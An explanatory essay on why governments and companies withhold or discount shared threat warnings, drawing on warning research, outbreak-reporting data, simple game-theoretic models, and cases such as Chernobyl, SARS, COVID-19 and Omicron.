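# Why governments and companies withhold or dismiss shared threat warnings, and how trust in the source affects their spread

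## What is a shared warning, and where can it fail?

A warning is a message that a specific harm is likely or already under way, sent so that someone else can act. Health ministries warn one another of outbreaks, aircraft makers warn airlines of cracked parts, intelligence services warn allies of attacks, and companies that build AI systems have begun to warn each other about ways of breaking their safeguards. The *source* is the person, organisation or state that someone gets the warning from, and the *recipient* is the one meant to act on it. Sometimes an *intermediary*, such as the World Health Organization, receives warnings from some parties and passes them to others. A warning counts as shared once it passes from one organisation to another. Many warnings are never shared, and recipients often do not act on the ones that are.

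### The steps a warning must pass

Sociologists have studied public warnings for floods, tornadoes and chemical spills since the middle of the twentieth century. *Communication of Emergency Public Warnings* (Mileti and Sorensen, 1990) reviewed more than 200 of these studies and divided a warning system into detection, management and public response. In the response stage, people hear a warning, understand it, believe it, see that it applies to them and decide what to do, looking for confirmation along the way. Warnings between organisations need more steps before they are sent, because the organisation with the information is often not one whose job is to warn others.

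Eight steps cover most cases. Take an invented example, a water company whose computer-controlled pump adds chlorine to the supply.

1. **Detection.** An engineer sees that the pump has gone over its dosing limit twice since a software update.
2. **Recognition as a danger to others.** She works out that the fault lies in the update and not in her own wiring, so every plant with the same pump has it.
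3. **Decision to tell.** Her managers agree to tell someone outside, although the overdoses broke the terms of the company's permit.
4. **Choice of channel.** They write to the national water regulator and not to the pump maker's sales desk.
5. **Triage.** A duty officer sorts the day's forty reports by urgency and plausibility and puts this one near the top.
6. **Belief.** The regulator's engineers accept that the fault is real, though this company has a name for blaming its suppliers.
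7. **Action.** The regulator tells plants to go back to the old software.
8. **Passing on.** It forwards the warning to regulators abroad, and in each of their offices the message starts again at triage.

If each of the seven steps from detection to action succeeds nine times in ten, independently of the others, the chance that a warning ends in action is 0.9^7, or about 48%. More than half the warnings would therefore fail, even though each step usually works. This estimate is crude because the steps are not really independent and holders can try more than once. For example, managers who expect the regulator to ignore them have less reason to write. Grabo, drawing on thirty years as a warning analyst for the US Department of Defense, observed in *Warning Intelligence* (1987) that intelligence services rarely issue a single warning. They usually issue a series of reports and estimates that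 grow firmer as the evidence builds up. Repetition helps if a duty officer overlooked the first letter, but not if every letter goes to the sales desk.

Grabo also stated as an axiom that a warning in an analyst's head is useless until it reaches the decision-maker and convinces them. The decision-maker has to know that a warning has been given, and has to trust the people giving it enough to act. A sentence on page nine of a routine bulletin may meet the sender's legal obligations and still fail that standard. Some other obstacles are mundane. Mileti and Sorensen's list of dilemmas for organisations includes whether the matter is theirs to deal with, whom to notify, whether they can describe the hazard, and who will be liable.

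### Withholding, discounting and the missing route

To outsiders, nearly every failed warning looks like a case where somebody knew about the threat and the people who could have prevented the harm did nothing. This pattern can have at least three different causes.

*Withholding* is the holder's failure to share a warning fully and on time. The water company might keep quiet to protect its permit, write six weeks late, or leave out the second overdose. *Discounting* means that the recipient gives the warning less weight because of who sent it. A regulator is not discounting if it checks the pump logs and finds nothing wrong, or if it believes the whole warning but decides that a recall would cost too much. In the remaining case, the company and the regulator are both willing to communicate, but no route connects them. Nobody has published an address, the only person who could receive the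 message lacks the security clearance to read it, or each office assumes that another is handling it. SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018) quotes the economist's list of the ingredients of surprise, which covers this last possibility as contingencies "that everyone assumes somebody else is taking care of".

Distinguishing these failures is useful because they need very different remedies. A fine for silence may persuade a company that is hiding something to speak up, but it does not help one that does not know whom to contact. A new hotline does not help when the recipient thinks the caller is lying, but evidence the recipient can check, or a go-between both sides trust, might. One failure can also cause another. A holder whose last three warnings went unanswered may not send a fourth, and a later investigator will find a case of withholding that began when recipients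 discounted the earlier warnings.

Real cases mix these failures. *Pearl Harbor* (Wohlstetter, 1962), the best-known study of a failed warning, examines the Japanese attack on the US Pacific Fleet in December 1941. American intelligence could read secret Japanese codes, and Washington could send vital information to its commanders. But the relevant information was scattered among agencies. Bureaucracy delayed some of it, and secrecy kept other parts from people who could have used them. The phrase "ignoring the warnings" leaves out most of what happened.

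### Sharing, reporting and response

People share warnings about AI under several kinds of arrangement, which are often treated as one. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) separates them. The Forum is the developers' own industry body, with Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as members. It therefore has an interest in how the arrangements are distinguished, but its distinctions are still useful.

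| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | Continuously, ahead of any particular event | After an event that meets set criteria, within a deadline | In real time, once someone has identified an incident |
| Direction | All parties give and receive | Usually from a company to an authority | Depends on the incident |
| Purpose | Learning and prevention | Oversight | Containment and repair |
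| In the water example | A call to the neighbouring water company | A notice to the regulator that the permit requires | Shutting off the pump and flushing the pipes |

Sharing is typically voluntary, while reporting is usually a legal duty. A duty to report settles two of the eight steps in advance, the decision to tell and the choice of channel, which helps when the holder would prefer to say nothing. Triage, belief and action remain as uncertain as before, and the Forum warns that an institution able to receive reports may be unable to act on them. Reports also go to the authority, so a rival company with the same flaw in its product learns of it only if the authority passes the warning on.

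Voluntary sharing can reach the rival directly. It can also cover near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not, which often fall below the threshold for a mandatory report. Its weakness is that it depends on trust. The Forum argues that companies share less when they fear a penalty, a lawsuit or the loss of a competitive advantage, and less still when telling a peer would oblige them to tell the regulator. A sharing scheme with a vague mandate can also fail to reach the people who most need a warning, because nobody has the job of receiving it.

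The Forum concludes that the law should define reportable incidents precisely and not too broadly, since a flood of trivial reports would hide the serious ones. That danger is real, but a narrow definition lets holders decide whether to report anything outside it, and this discretion is what allows them to withhold warnings. Because the Forum is a trade association of holders, it is not the most neutral judge of how much discretion they should have.

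### Signal, noise and hindsight

Wohlstetter also wrote about a flood of reports, and she borrowed two terms from communications engineering to describe it. A *signal* is a sign of the danger that is actually coming. *Noise* is the mass of irrelevant and contradictory signs around it, including those that point convincingly to something else. Someone who receives a warning usually has to decide whether it deserves attention ahead of many others, as well as whether it is true.

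Grabo described the same thing from the analyst's point of view. Once people recognise a crisis, large numbers of reports arrive from foreign governments, the press, helpful citizens, cranks, psychics and the enemy's own disinformation service. Analysts can accept some reports and reject others, but they can neither confirm nor refute a large part of them at the time. Two reports that seem to support each other may come from a single source. Later investigators do better partly because they can read material that reached nobody in time, such as foreign newspapers that had not yet been translated.

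They also know the outcome. "After the event, of course, a signal is always crystal clear," Wohlstetter wrote. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff quoted that passage and tested the idea in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper. He gave students short accounts of little-known events, including a British campaign against the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814, and asked how likely each of four outcomes had been. Some students got only the account. Others were also told the "true" outcome, which for most of them was false. In one group, students who weren't told an outcome gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those told that the British had won gave it 57%. In all 24 comparisons, students rated an outcome as more likely when they were told it had happened, by 10.8 percentage points on average.

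The outcome students believed in also affected how relevant they found the evidence. The account mentioned that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students who believed the British had won found this highly relevant, while those who believed the Gurkhas had won found it much less so. In a further experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as if they did not know the outcome, and they still overestimated what they would have known.

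It is still unclear how large the effect is. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an atlas of repeated studies, lists one successful replication and two failed ones. The successful one had 890 participants and found a medium-sized effect of 0.60 standard deviations. One of the failures, Seda and colleagues' *Hindsight Bias* (2025), tested 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference, with a pooled effect of only 0.12. Both failures focus on depressive symptoms and share much of their wording, so they may describe the same sample. Even an effect as large as Fischhoff's original 10.8 points would not make people see a warning where there was none. A memo that names the target and the date is a warning no matter who reads it or when. But most material is ambiguous, and hindsight distorts how people read it.

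Witnesses can also misremember what they predicted. Fischhoff and Beyth (1974), in *I Knew It Would Happen*, asked Israeli students to predict the outcomes of President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union, and later asked them to recall their predictions. About three-quarters tended to remember giving higher odds than they had to events they believed had happened. The share was 67% after two weeks and 84% after three to six months. Officials who testify a year after a disaster that they saw it coming may therefore be sincere but mistaken, so dated documents are better evidence of what they expected.

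### The warnings nobody counts

Hindsight distorts the cases that investigators study, and the selection of those cases is a separate problem. Governments set up inquiries after disasters, so the record contains many true warnings that failed but few warnings that worked or were false. Of the warnings that worked, Grabo wrote, "A non-event attracts no attention." A successful warning may even look like an error. Betts (1978), in *Analysis, War, and Decision*, cites the historian Avi Shlaim on an attacker who calls off the plan because the victim has seen it coming. The analysts' forecast of war then appears wrong, and their standing suffers.

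The missing false alarms matter just as much. Betts repeats a story about a veteran British Foreign Office official who served from 1903 to 1950. Every year worriers told him war was coming, every year he denied it, and he was "only wrong twice". His record was very accurate, but people would think him a fool if they studied only 1914 and 1939, or a sage if they left those years out.

For tornadoes, the US National Weather Service keeps a fuller count, tracking hits, misses and false alarms every year. According to Bewley, Brinson and colleagues (2025), in *Independent Evaluation of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration’s National Weather Service*, its targets are to have warnings in force for at least 72% of tornado activity and to keep false alarms to no more than 71% of all warnings. It met the false-alarm target in nine of twelve years and consistently missed the detection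 target. So a respected warning service may roughly meet its false-alarm target even when seven in ten of its warnings are false alarms. An investigator who saw only the files on deadly tornadoes would miss those false alarms, and might conclude that people who ignore sirens are simply irrational. Bewley and colleagues also found that the service's parent agency does not measure whether its warnings lead people to protect themselves.

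Betts concluded from the history of surprise attacks that intelligence failures are inevitable. Evidence is ambiguous, reforms decay, and leaders often dismiss correct estimates. The usual remedies, such as assuming the worst or appointing a devil's advocate, create new problems as they solve old ones. An agency that assumes the worst will miss fewer attacks but raise more false alarms, which can weaken later warnings. Israel's command rated the risk of attack higher in May 1973 than in October, when the attack came. By Betts's account, because the chief of staff had been wrong in May, he could no longer argue effectively against the intelligence officers in October, when he was right. The organisational reforms that Israelis proposed afterwards had counterparts in Washington, where intelligence had also failed to foresee the war.

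*Are Intelligence Failures Still Inevitable?* (Wirtz, 2024) describes a paradox the field has studied since Betts: accurate signals are always somewhere in the pipeline before a major failure, yet major failures still happen. With enough messages in the pipeline, some will fit almost any outcome, so finding one afterwards proves little until someone counts the similar messages that pointed elsewhere. "Inevitable" means that failures will never fall to zero, but they could still become much rarer. Betts was also writing about enemies who hide and deceive, whereas some warnings concern hazards that don't, such as a faulty pump.

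Finding out whether failures are becoming rarer requires counting successes as well as failures. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, point out that intelligence agencies are blamed for both false alarms and misses, and propose agreed measures of accuracy in place of a new round of blame after each failure. There seems to be no public tally of warnings shared between governments, or between companies, like the one for tornadoes.

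## Why do governments withhold warnings that other countries need?

Researchers have used the World Health Organization's (WHO) notices of verified outbreaks to measure the time between the start of an outbreak and the day the public first heard of it. Between 1996 and 2014, the median delay was 32 days. Part of that delay was the time it took to detect the disease. But governments also keep quiet about outbreaks, reactor accidents and other dangers they have already found, mostly because a warning harms the country that issues it.

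### Who pays for a warning

A government that reports an outbreak can lose trade and tourism, while most of the benefit goes to countries that gain time to prepare and bear none of those losses. When Peru reported cholera in 1991, its neighbours immediately banned Peruvian food. Peru lost about $790 million in food sales and tourism, far more than the epidemic cost it in illness and lost work. India's announcement of plague in 1994 cost it about $2.3 billion, according to the briefing note *Outbreak-Related Travel Restrictions*, although the disease killed only about fifty people. Think Global Health estimates that Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone lost $2.2 billion during the West African Ebola epidemic, but that figure overstates the cost of reporting because it includes damage from the disease itself as well as from trade and travel restrictions.

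WHO usually advises against such restrictions, but many governments impose them anyway, as 47 states did during the 2009 influenza pandemic. Worsnop (2016), in *Domestic politics and the WHO's International Health Regulations*, argues that these governments wanted political cover, because closing a border can show voters that their leaders are doing something. If so, the restrictions depend on politics in the countries that impose them, and the country with the outbreak can do little to prevent them. Worsnop (2017), in *Provoking Barriers*, found that close to a quarter of states put up barriers against WHO's advice both in 2009 and during the 2014 Ebola outbreak. Governments cannot credibly promise not to impose restrictions next time, so whoever finds the next outbreak has a reason to hide it.

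A government that is willing to warn other countries may not know about a threat if nobody reports it to the ministry. The first person to know is usually someone like a hospital director, mayor or plant manager, who may keep quiet because their superiors could blame them for the danger or for raising a false alarm. A 2026 survey and interview study of field epidemiologists, *The barriers and enablers of outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region*, found political, behavioural and bureaucratic obstacles to reporting below the national level, as well as shortages of staff and laboratories.

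Governments may also withhold a warning to protect the methods they used to learn of the danger. If a government intercepted another state's messages, a warning could reveal that it can read them. The United States limited who saw decoded Japanese messages before Pearl Harbor for this reason, and states that share tips about terrorist plots face the same problem.

### When reporting pays

A short model puts these costs together. Suppose a government has found a danger that other countries do not yet know about. If it reports, they impose restrictions that cost it *T* and send aid worth *A*, so reporting costs *T* − *A*. If it keeps quiet, someone finds out anyway with probability *q*. The government then suffers the same restrictions plus a penalty *P*, such as lost trust abroad or resignations at home. Silence also lets the danger do extra damage *D* inside the country whether or not anyone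 finds out, because help comes late and people take no precautions. A government that counts only its own costs reports when

*T* − *A* < *q*(*T* + *P*) + *D*,

which is the same as *q* > (*T* − *A* − *D*)/(*T* + *P*).

Take *T* = 10, *A* = 1, *P* = 4 and *D* = 2. These numbers are purely illustrative. Reporting then costs 9 and silence costs 14*q* + 2, so reporting pays only if the chance of discovery is above 0.5. Changing one number at a time moves that threshold:

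| Change | Reporting pays if *q* exceeds |
|---|---|
| None | 0.50 |
| Penalty *P* doubles from 4 to 8 | 0.39 |
| Aid *A* rises from 1 to 4 | 0.29 |
| Restrictions *T* halve from 10 to 5 | 0.22 |

A larger penalty encourages a government to report only if it thinks someone might find out about the outbreak. If *q* is zero, the penalty has no effect, but the government will still report once *T* falls below *A* + *D*, which is 3 here. The formula has no term for harm to other countries, so a government can follow it exactly and still make a decision that is terrible for them.

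A mayor's threshold for reporting can be higher than the national government's. Suppose reporting would end the mayor's career (*T* = 10), foreign aid goes to the capital, and the sick are mostly in someone else's district, so *A* and *D* are both zero. With *P* still at 4, the threshold rises to 10/14, or 0.71. When *q* is between 0.5 and 0.71, the national government would want to report and the mayor would not.

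Doubt about the danger also gives governments a reason to wait. Let *p* be the probability that the outbreak is real. Suppose that restrictions and aid follow a report either way, but that a government loses by staying silent only if the outbreak is real. It then does better by reporting when *T* − *A* < *p*[*q*(*T* + *P*) + *D*]. Even a government certain of being found out (*q* = 1) would wait until it was about 56% sure (9/16). This version overstates the case for waiting, because other countries would lift some restrictions once the alarm proved false.

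*Incentives for surveillance and reporting of infectious disease outbreaks* (Laxminarayan and Malani, 2006) presents a fuller game-theoretic model in which trading partners also react when a country reports nothing. They may impose "preemptive sanctions" merely because they fear an outbreak there. These seemingly unfair sanctions reduce the extra losses from reporting, because a country that stays silent no longer escapes all restrictions. Better laboratories can make silence more attractive, because trading partners worry less when a country with good tests reports nothing.

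### Chernobyl, SARS, Wuhan and Omicron

Reactor 4 at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded in the early hours of 26 April 1986. On the morning of 28 April, a worker set off a radiation alarm at Forsmark, a nuclear plant in Sweden more than 1,000 kilometres away. The Swedes soon suspected a Soviet reactor and asked Moscow, but officials there at first denied knowing of any accident. Soviet television broadcast a statement of a few sentences that evening, almost 68 hours after the explosion.

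Under the model, a single, well-informed Soviet government would have reported the accident. Nobody can hide a radioactive cloud for long, and with *q* = 1 the illustrative cost of silence is 16, against 9 for reporting. But the plant's managers, who had the most to fear from blame, first told Moscow that the reactor was intact. Experience may also have misled the leadership. The Soviet Union did not admit to a 1957 explosion of nuclear waste at its Mayak plant until 1989, so in 1986 its officials had some reason to think that silence worked.

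Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), a lung disease caused by a coronavirus, was easier to hide. According to *Internet and Free Press Are Associated with Reduced Lags*, China's health ministry reported 300 cases and five deaths to WHO on 11 February 2003 and later dated the start of the outbreak to 16 November 2002, 87 days before that report. In late February an infected physician travelled from Guangzhou to Hong Kong. The disease went on to reach 29 countries, infect more than 8,000 people and cost the world economy an estimated $30–100 billion.

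China's silence about SARS broke no international rule. The regulations then in force covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever, and states often failed to report even those because they feared the effect on travel and trade, according to *Impediments to global surveillance of infectious diseases*. People in Guangdong province sent millions of phone and internet messages about the disease. These messages, along with private reporting networks, prompted WHO to question the Chinese government, according to the Transparency Policy Project. In April 2003, Beijing's official case count jumped from 37 to 339, and China dismissed its health minister and the capital's mayor.

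A sign of SARS had reached people outside China much earlier. Canada's Global Public Health Intelligence Network (GPHIN), which scans news reports, flagged an unusual respiratory illness in Guangdong on 27 November 2002, only 11 days after the outbreak began. *Use of Unstructured Event-Based Reports for Global Infectious Disease Surveillance* rightly presents this as evidence of the system's potential, but an unusual respiratory illness in winter is much easier to recognize as a warning in hindsight.

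Other countries learned of the COVID-19 outbreak within weeks of the first known cases, but they lacked information about how the disease spread. On 31 December 2019 Wuhan's health commission posted a public notice about a cluster of pneumonia cases, and WHO's office in China found it on the commission's website. WHO asked for confirmation the next day and got an answer on 3 January. Through the first half of January, while Wuhan and its province held their annual political congresses, the city reported almost no new cases. China announced on 20 January that the virus passed between people and locked Wuhan down three days later.

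The genome has a similar history. A Shanghai laboratory had the sequence by 5 January, and its head and an Australian colleague released it on 11 January without official permission. The authorities closed the laboratory for "rectification" the next day. KBIA's *There's a global pandemic treaty that's signed -- and in 'limbo.'* (2026) quotes a drug-industry representative who says the early upload "worked incredibly well" because it let companies start on vaccines. The government as a whole benefited from the release, even though the scientist responsible suffered for it.

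South Africa faced travel restrictions after promptly reporting a new coronavirus variant, later named Omicron, that its scientists had found. It notified WHO on 24 November 2021 and announced the variant publicly the next day. That evening, Britain announced a ban on flights from six southern African countries, and the European Union and the United States soon brought in their own restrictions. The Netherlands later found Omicron in samples taken on 19 November, five days before South Africa notified WHO. South Africa's foreign ministry compared the bans to a punishment for good genetic sequencing.

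South Africa may have reported the variant because *q* was high. Botswana and Hong Kong were sequencing the same variant, and South African scientists already shared their data routinely, so no minister had to decide whether to report it. But other governments saw what happened to South Africa, and the next one to find a variant will probably assign a higher value to *T*.

The bans were not as clearly pointless as critics suggest. In *International Border Restrictions During COVID-19 as Global Health Security Theatre*, Worsnop notes that WHO advised against travel restrictions because they bring little public health benefit and can cause a range of harms. But Australia and New Zealand kept COVID-19 out for long periods with their borders closed. Closing a border to one region after a variant has already spread is a much weaker measure, but a government that believes its border controls work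 will not give them up to improve another country's incentive to share warnings.

### What the outbreak records show

Four cases chosen for their fame cannot show how common withholding is. Chan, Brewer and colleagues (2010), in *Global capacity for emerging infectious disease detection*, reviewed all of WHO's outbreak notices from 1996 to 2009. For 281 outbreaks, they estimated when the disease began, when someone discovered it and when the public first heard. The median time from the start of an outbreak was 23 days to discovery and 32 to public communication. The chance that a still-undiscovered outbreak would be discovered on any given day rose by 7.3% a year, and the equivalent rate for public communication rose by 6.2%. WHO's Western Pacific region, which includes China, was the only one where the improvement in discovery was statistically significant on its own. Brewer wrote in MDedge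 that median discovery time fell from 30 days in 1996 to 14 in 2008, but that nobody had yet shown that faster detection led to better outcomes.

Kluberg, Mekaru and colleagues (2016), in *Global Capacity for Emerging Infectious Disease Detection, 1996–2014*, extended the series to 347 outbreaks. Over the longer period, discovery of outbreaks improved by 5.5% a year, but communication about them improved by only 2.5%. This gap is what one would expect if the remaining obstacle was partly unwillingness to announce outbreaks.

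Kluberg and colleagues also sorted outbreaks by how democratic the country was in that year. They saw no noteworthy trend in either delay. But subtracting their median discovery time from their median communication time gives a pattern:

| Political system | Days to discovery | Days to public communication | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most democratic quarter | 17 | 23 | 6 |
| Second quarter | 23.5 | 32 | 8.5 |
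| Third quarter | 35 | 47 | 12 |
| Most autocratic quarter | 10 | 32.5 | 22.5 |

The most autocratic countries discovered outbreaks soonest but took longest to announce them after discovery. This is only suggestive, because the difference between two medians is not the median delay of individual outbreaks, the margins of error are wide, and the groups differ in region and disease. The pattern does fit the finding of *Internet and Free Press Are Associated with Reduced Lags* that countries with more internet use and a freer press (which raises *q*) had shorter reporting delays.

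Worsnop (2019) tests motive more directly in *Concealing Disease*. She coded how promptly states reported outbreaks from 1996 to 2014 and compared two explanations for delay. Slow countries may lack the laboratories and staff to report sooner, or they may expect trade and travel barriers and prefer to wait. She found evidence that unwillingness delays reports, and concluded that better surveillance alone may not be enough to speed them up. Her inference about motive is indirect because no dataset records ministers' reasoning.

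Meningitis reporting in Africa is closer to an experiment, because *T* and *A* changed at different times. *Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks* (Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani, 2014) uses reports to WHO from 54 African countries between 1966 and 2002. After an outbreak linked to the 1987 Hajj, the pilgrimage to Mecca, countries that reported meningitis faced stricter vaccination rules for their pilgrims, and reporting fell. Later, reporting an outbreak became a way to obtain vaccine, and reporting rose. Other things also changed in those decades, but reporting moved in the direction the model predicts both times.

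All these studies begin from outbreaks that WHO eventually published, so their data exclude any that a government successfully hid. The true delays are probably longer than the measured ones.

### Verification or concealment?

Officials who delay a warning usually say they were checking the facts, and some of them were. A hospital may see a dozen pneumonia cases in a week without there being an epidemic. A report sent on the first day contains little that a recipient can use, and India's losses in 1994 show how much a country can lose by announcing an outbreak that turns out to be small. Under Kluberg and colleagues' definition, discovery can be as early as a patient's visit to a doctor, so some of the time between "discovery" and announcement is the time it took someone to understand what the doctor had seen.

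Waiting for laboratory confirmation does not explain all of the delay. In the same data, the median time to confirmation was 36 days, four days longer than the median time to public communication. Many governments and private networks evidently told the public before the laboratory results came back. Governments can warn people of an unexplained illness and say that tests are under way.

Officials' actions during a delay are better evidence of whether they are still verifying a threat than the length of the delay. Officials who are trying to verify a threat order more tests, ask other laboratories for help and want to hear from doctors. In Wuhan, some of the uncertainty was real. The ophthalmologist Li Wenliang warned colleagues on 30 December about cases of SARS, but the disease was a different one. The police reprimanded him for spreading rumours, which could not have helped identify the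 disease. On 14 January, the head of China's National Health Commission told provincial officials in a closed teleconference that the outbreak was the most serious challenge since SARS. The public did not learn that the virus spread between people until six days later. Officials already had enough evidence to be worried by 14 January, so a lack of it does not fully explain those six days.

### What the treaties change

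Each of these disasters produced a treaty or a revision of one, and the model gives a way to compare them.

The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, adopted five months after Chernobyl, requires states to promptly tell the countries at risk, directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency, when an accident could release radiation across a border at levels that matter for safety. This raises *P* a little because silence now breaks a treaty, but the convention sets no punishment. States may also choose whether to report accidents with nuclear weapons. A companion convention on assistance raises *A*. Neither convention limits the restrictions other countries may place on the reporting state's exports, so *T* does not change.

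Monitoring stations have probably done more, though only up to a point, by raising *q*, the chance in the model that others find the danger and can show whose it is. In autumn 2017, stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive metal, but no country reported an accident. Measurements pointed to the southern Urals, where the Mayak plant reprocesses nuclear fuel, and Russia denied that the plant was responsible.

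For disease, the main treaty is the International Health Regulations. *Policy challenges in the provision of COVID-19 border screening* traces them to a bargain dating back to the first international sanitary conference in 1851, under which states notify one another of disease and in return limit measures that damage trade. The 2005 revision, which took effect in 2007, strengthened the duty to notify. States must assess any unusual health event, whatever the disease, against four questions about its seriousness, novelty, likely spread and risk of trade restrictions. If the answer to any two is yes, they must notify WHO within 24 hours.

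The revision also let WHO's director-general use other sources of information without waiting for the government concerned, as Legge (2025) explains. WHO can ask a government to respond to a rumour, and if the government refuses to cooperate and the risk is serious, WHO can tell other countries what it knows. This change deliberately increased *q*, which had already been rising in practice. GPHIN was the first to pick up 56% of 578 outbreaks that WHO verified between 1998 and 2001.

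The results were mixed. Kluberg and colleagues found that undiscovered outbreaks came to light at a rate 84% higher after June 2007 than before, but the rate of public communication rose by only 18%, too little to distinguish from no change. The treaty may not have caused even the gain in discovery, because the same comparison showed a larger effect with 2005 as the dividing year. *Is the reporting timeliness gap for avian flu and H1N1 outbreaks* concludes that the gap between unofficial and official reports did shrink with the new regulations, but notes that a sharp fall in 2003 may have distorted its results.

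One reason for the weak effect on communication may be that the regulations also let WHO's director-general declare a public health emergency of international concern, which raises *T*. Worsnop argues that such a declaration provokes trade and travel barriers when nothing deters states from imposing them. *The Unintended Consequences of Information Provision* (Worsnop, Grépin and colleagues, 2022) found that more states imposed border restrictions when WHO made its declarations about COVID-19. The virus was spreading at the same time, so the declarations may not have been the cause. But a government deciding whether to notify WHO has to consider that its report could lead to a declaration, and that WHO cannot make other states follow its advice on borders.

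The 2024 amendments, in force since September 2025, mostly change *A*. They add a financing mechanism, provisions on access to vaccines and other health products, and a higher alarm level called a pandemic emergency. A new committee of member states oversees implementation, but it has no power to punish, so *P* barely changes. The amendments also do little for local officials who are afraid to report. During the negotiations, Think Global Health pointed out that the drafts addressed weak surveillance and fear of restrictions but neglected political and economic barriers inside countries. The United States rejected the amendments, and its withdrawal from WHO took effect on 22 January 2026, as reported in Rebel News' *WHO missed another deadline on its pandemic pathogen deal*, an article hostile to the treaty.

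WHO's member states adopted a separate Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, but it is not yet in force. It cannot open for signature until they finish an annex on pathogen access and benefit sharing (PABS), which would set out how countries share samples and genetic sequences and what they get in return. They missed the original deadline of May 2026. In September, negotiators had still not agreed on what a country must do when it detects a dangerous pathogen, according to Ramakrishnan's *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (2026). Two more weeks of talks ended on 13 November without a final text, and WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gave the new target as May 2027.

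The dispute is largely about whether *A* should be guaranteed by contract. Under the agreement, participating manufacturers would aim to give WHO rapid access to 20% of their vaccines, drugs and tests in a pandemic emergency, at least half of it as a donation. Poorer countries got COVID-19 vaccines late, and they want a guarantee that whoever shares a sample will receive the products made from it. KBIA reports that some want a database open only to users who register and sign contracts with WHO. Richer countries want data that any scientist can use immediately. Both sides have a reasonable case. The meningitis evidence suggests that countries report more when they receive vaccine for doing so, but every condition on access could also slow the scientists who need the data. Neither version would have prevented the travel bans on South Africa, because the annex covers what a country receives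 for its data, not how other countries treat its travellers.

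## Why do companies withhold warnings from rivals, customers and regulators?

Companies face much the same problem as governments, because sending a warning burdens the sender and mostly benefits others. But a company also has to choose whom to tell. The Congressional Research Service's *Legislation to Facilitate Cybersecurity Information Sharing* says that hacked firms usually go to the FBI or the Secret Service hoping for arrests, to other companies hoping to improve everyone's security, and to customers so that they can watch their accounts for fraud. Listed companies must also announce anything that could affect investors' decisions. Each audience can hurt the company in a different way, and a firm may be frank with one and tell another nothing.

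Suppose the maker of the chlorine pump in the earlier example finds the fault in its own software update. A full technical warning would show rivals how its controller works, and the maker could lose its competitive lead. Water companies might buy their next pump elsewhere. If the overdoses made anyone ill, the warning would help a court establish what the maker knew and when. The maker's lawyers might worry that competition authorities would treat regular technical exchanges with rivals as collusion, and its contract with the water company might forbid it to share data from the plant. If other makers already publish their faults, it can read their warnings without publishing its own, which economists call free-riding.

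These motives need different remedies. An intermediary that removes names can protect a company's reputation but cannot release it from a contract, and an exemption from antitrust law does not stop a customer from suing. Free-riding is especially hard to stop. Even if lawyers solved all the other problems, a company would still do better by leaving the reports to others, as long as each one took an engineer a day to write.

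### A game between two rivals

Suppose two firms make similar machines, and each knows of a fault that the other's machine probably has too. A firm that warns its rival loses 2 units of value in engineers' time and secrets, and the rival gains 6. If both share, each ends up 4 units better off than if neither had. But whatever the rival does, a firm is 2 units better off keeping quiet, so both stay silent and gain nothing. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

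Now suppose that a rival's accident also costs the silent firm 3, because frightened customers avoid both brands. Sharing still costs 2 but prevents a loss of 3, so the firm is better off sharing whatever the rival does.

| Cost to the firm of a rival's accident | Firm's choice | Payoff if rival shares | Payoff if rival stays silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Share | 4 | −2 |
| 0 | Stay silent | 6 | 0 |
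| 3 | Share | 4 | −2 |
| 3 | Stay silent | 3 | −3 |

A firm does better to share its warning if a rival's accident would make it lose more than 2, the amount it loses by sharing. Nuclear power is the standard example, since an accident at one plant can turn the public against all of them.

A firm that keeps quiet can also gain customers when its rival has an accident. If that gain were worth 3, the full cost of sharing would rise from 2 to 5. If it were worth more than 4, both firms would be better off when neither shared. They would then refuse to sign even an enforceable agreement to share, although their customers would still want one.

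Firms that deal with each other for years have another reason to share. Suppose each firm shares until it catches the other holding something back, then never shares again. A firm that stays silent then earns 6 once instead of 4 every round, so sharing pays as long as the firm values the next round at least a third as much as the current one. But a firm can rarely tell whether its rival is hiding a fault or has found none, so the threat to stop sharing is weak.

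### When would competitors share?

Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, deliberately left out any gain from a rival's misfortune and still found that firms would not share voluntarily. In their model, each of two firms decides how much to spend on security and passes on a fraction *θ* of what that spending produces. Firm *i* chooses its spending *x*ᵢ to minimise

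*P*(*x*ᵢ, *θ*ⱼ*x*ⱼ) × *L* + *x*ᵢ,

where *L* is its loss from a security breach, *P* is the probability of a breach, and *θ*ⱼ*x*ⱼ is what it receives from the other firm.

In the simplest version, a dollar's worth of shared information protects a firm as well as a dollar of its own spending. Suppose each firm would spend 100 without sharing. If both have to share half of what they produce, each can spend about 67 and get the same protection, because it receives about 33 worth of information from the other. If one firm secretly stops sharing, the other goes back to spending 100, and the cheat still receives half of that, so it needs to spend only 50. The other firm has the same incentive to stop sharing, and when both do, each spends 100 again.

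Gordon and colleagues conclude that the only equilibrium is for nobody to share. They suggest that a sharing body could remedy this by charging each member for the other members' losses and paying it a fixed subsidy. A firm would then minimise everyone's costs by minimising its own. This works in theory, but the body would have to verify every loss and know how spending affects every member's risk. Few firms seem likely to join a body that charges them for their competitors' losses.

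Even enforced sharing does not always make firms more secure. In one of their numerical examples, the chance of a breach rises from 0.185% to 0.194%, because the firm cuts its own security spending so much that the shared information does not make up for it. The firm is still better off overall, but its customers may not be.

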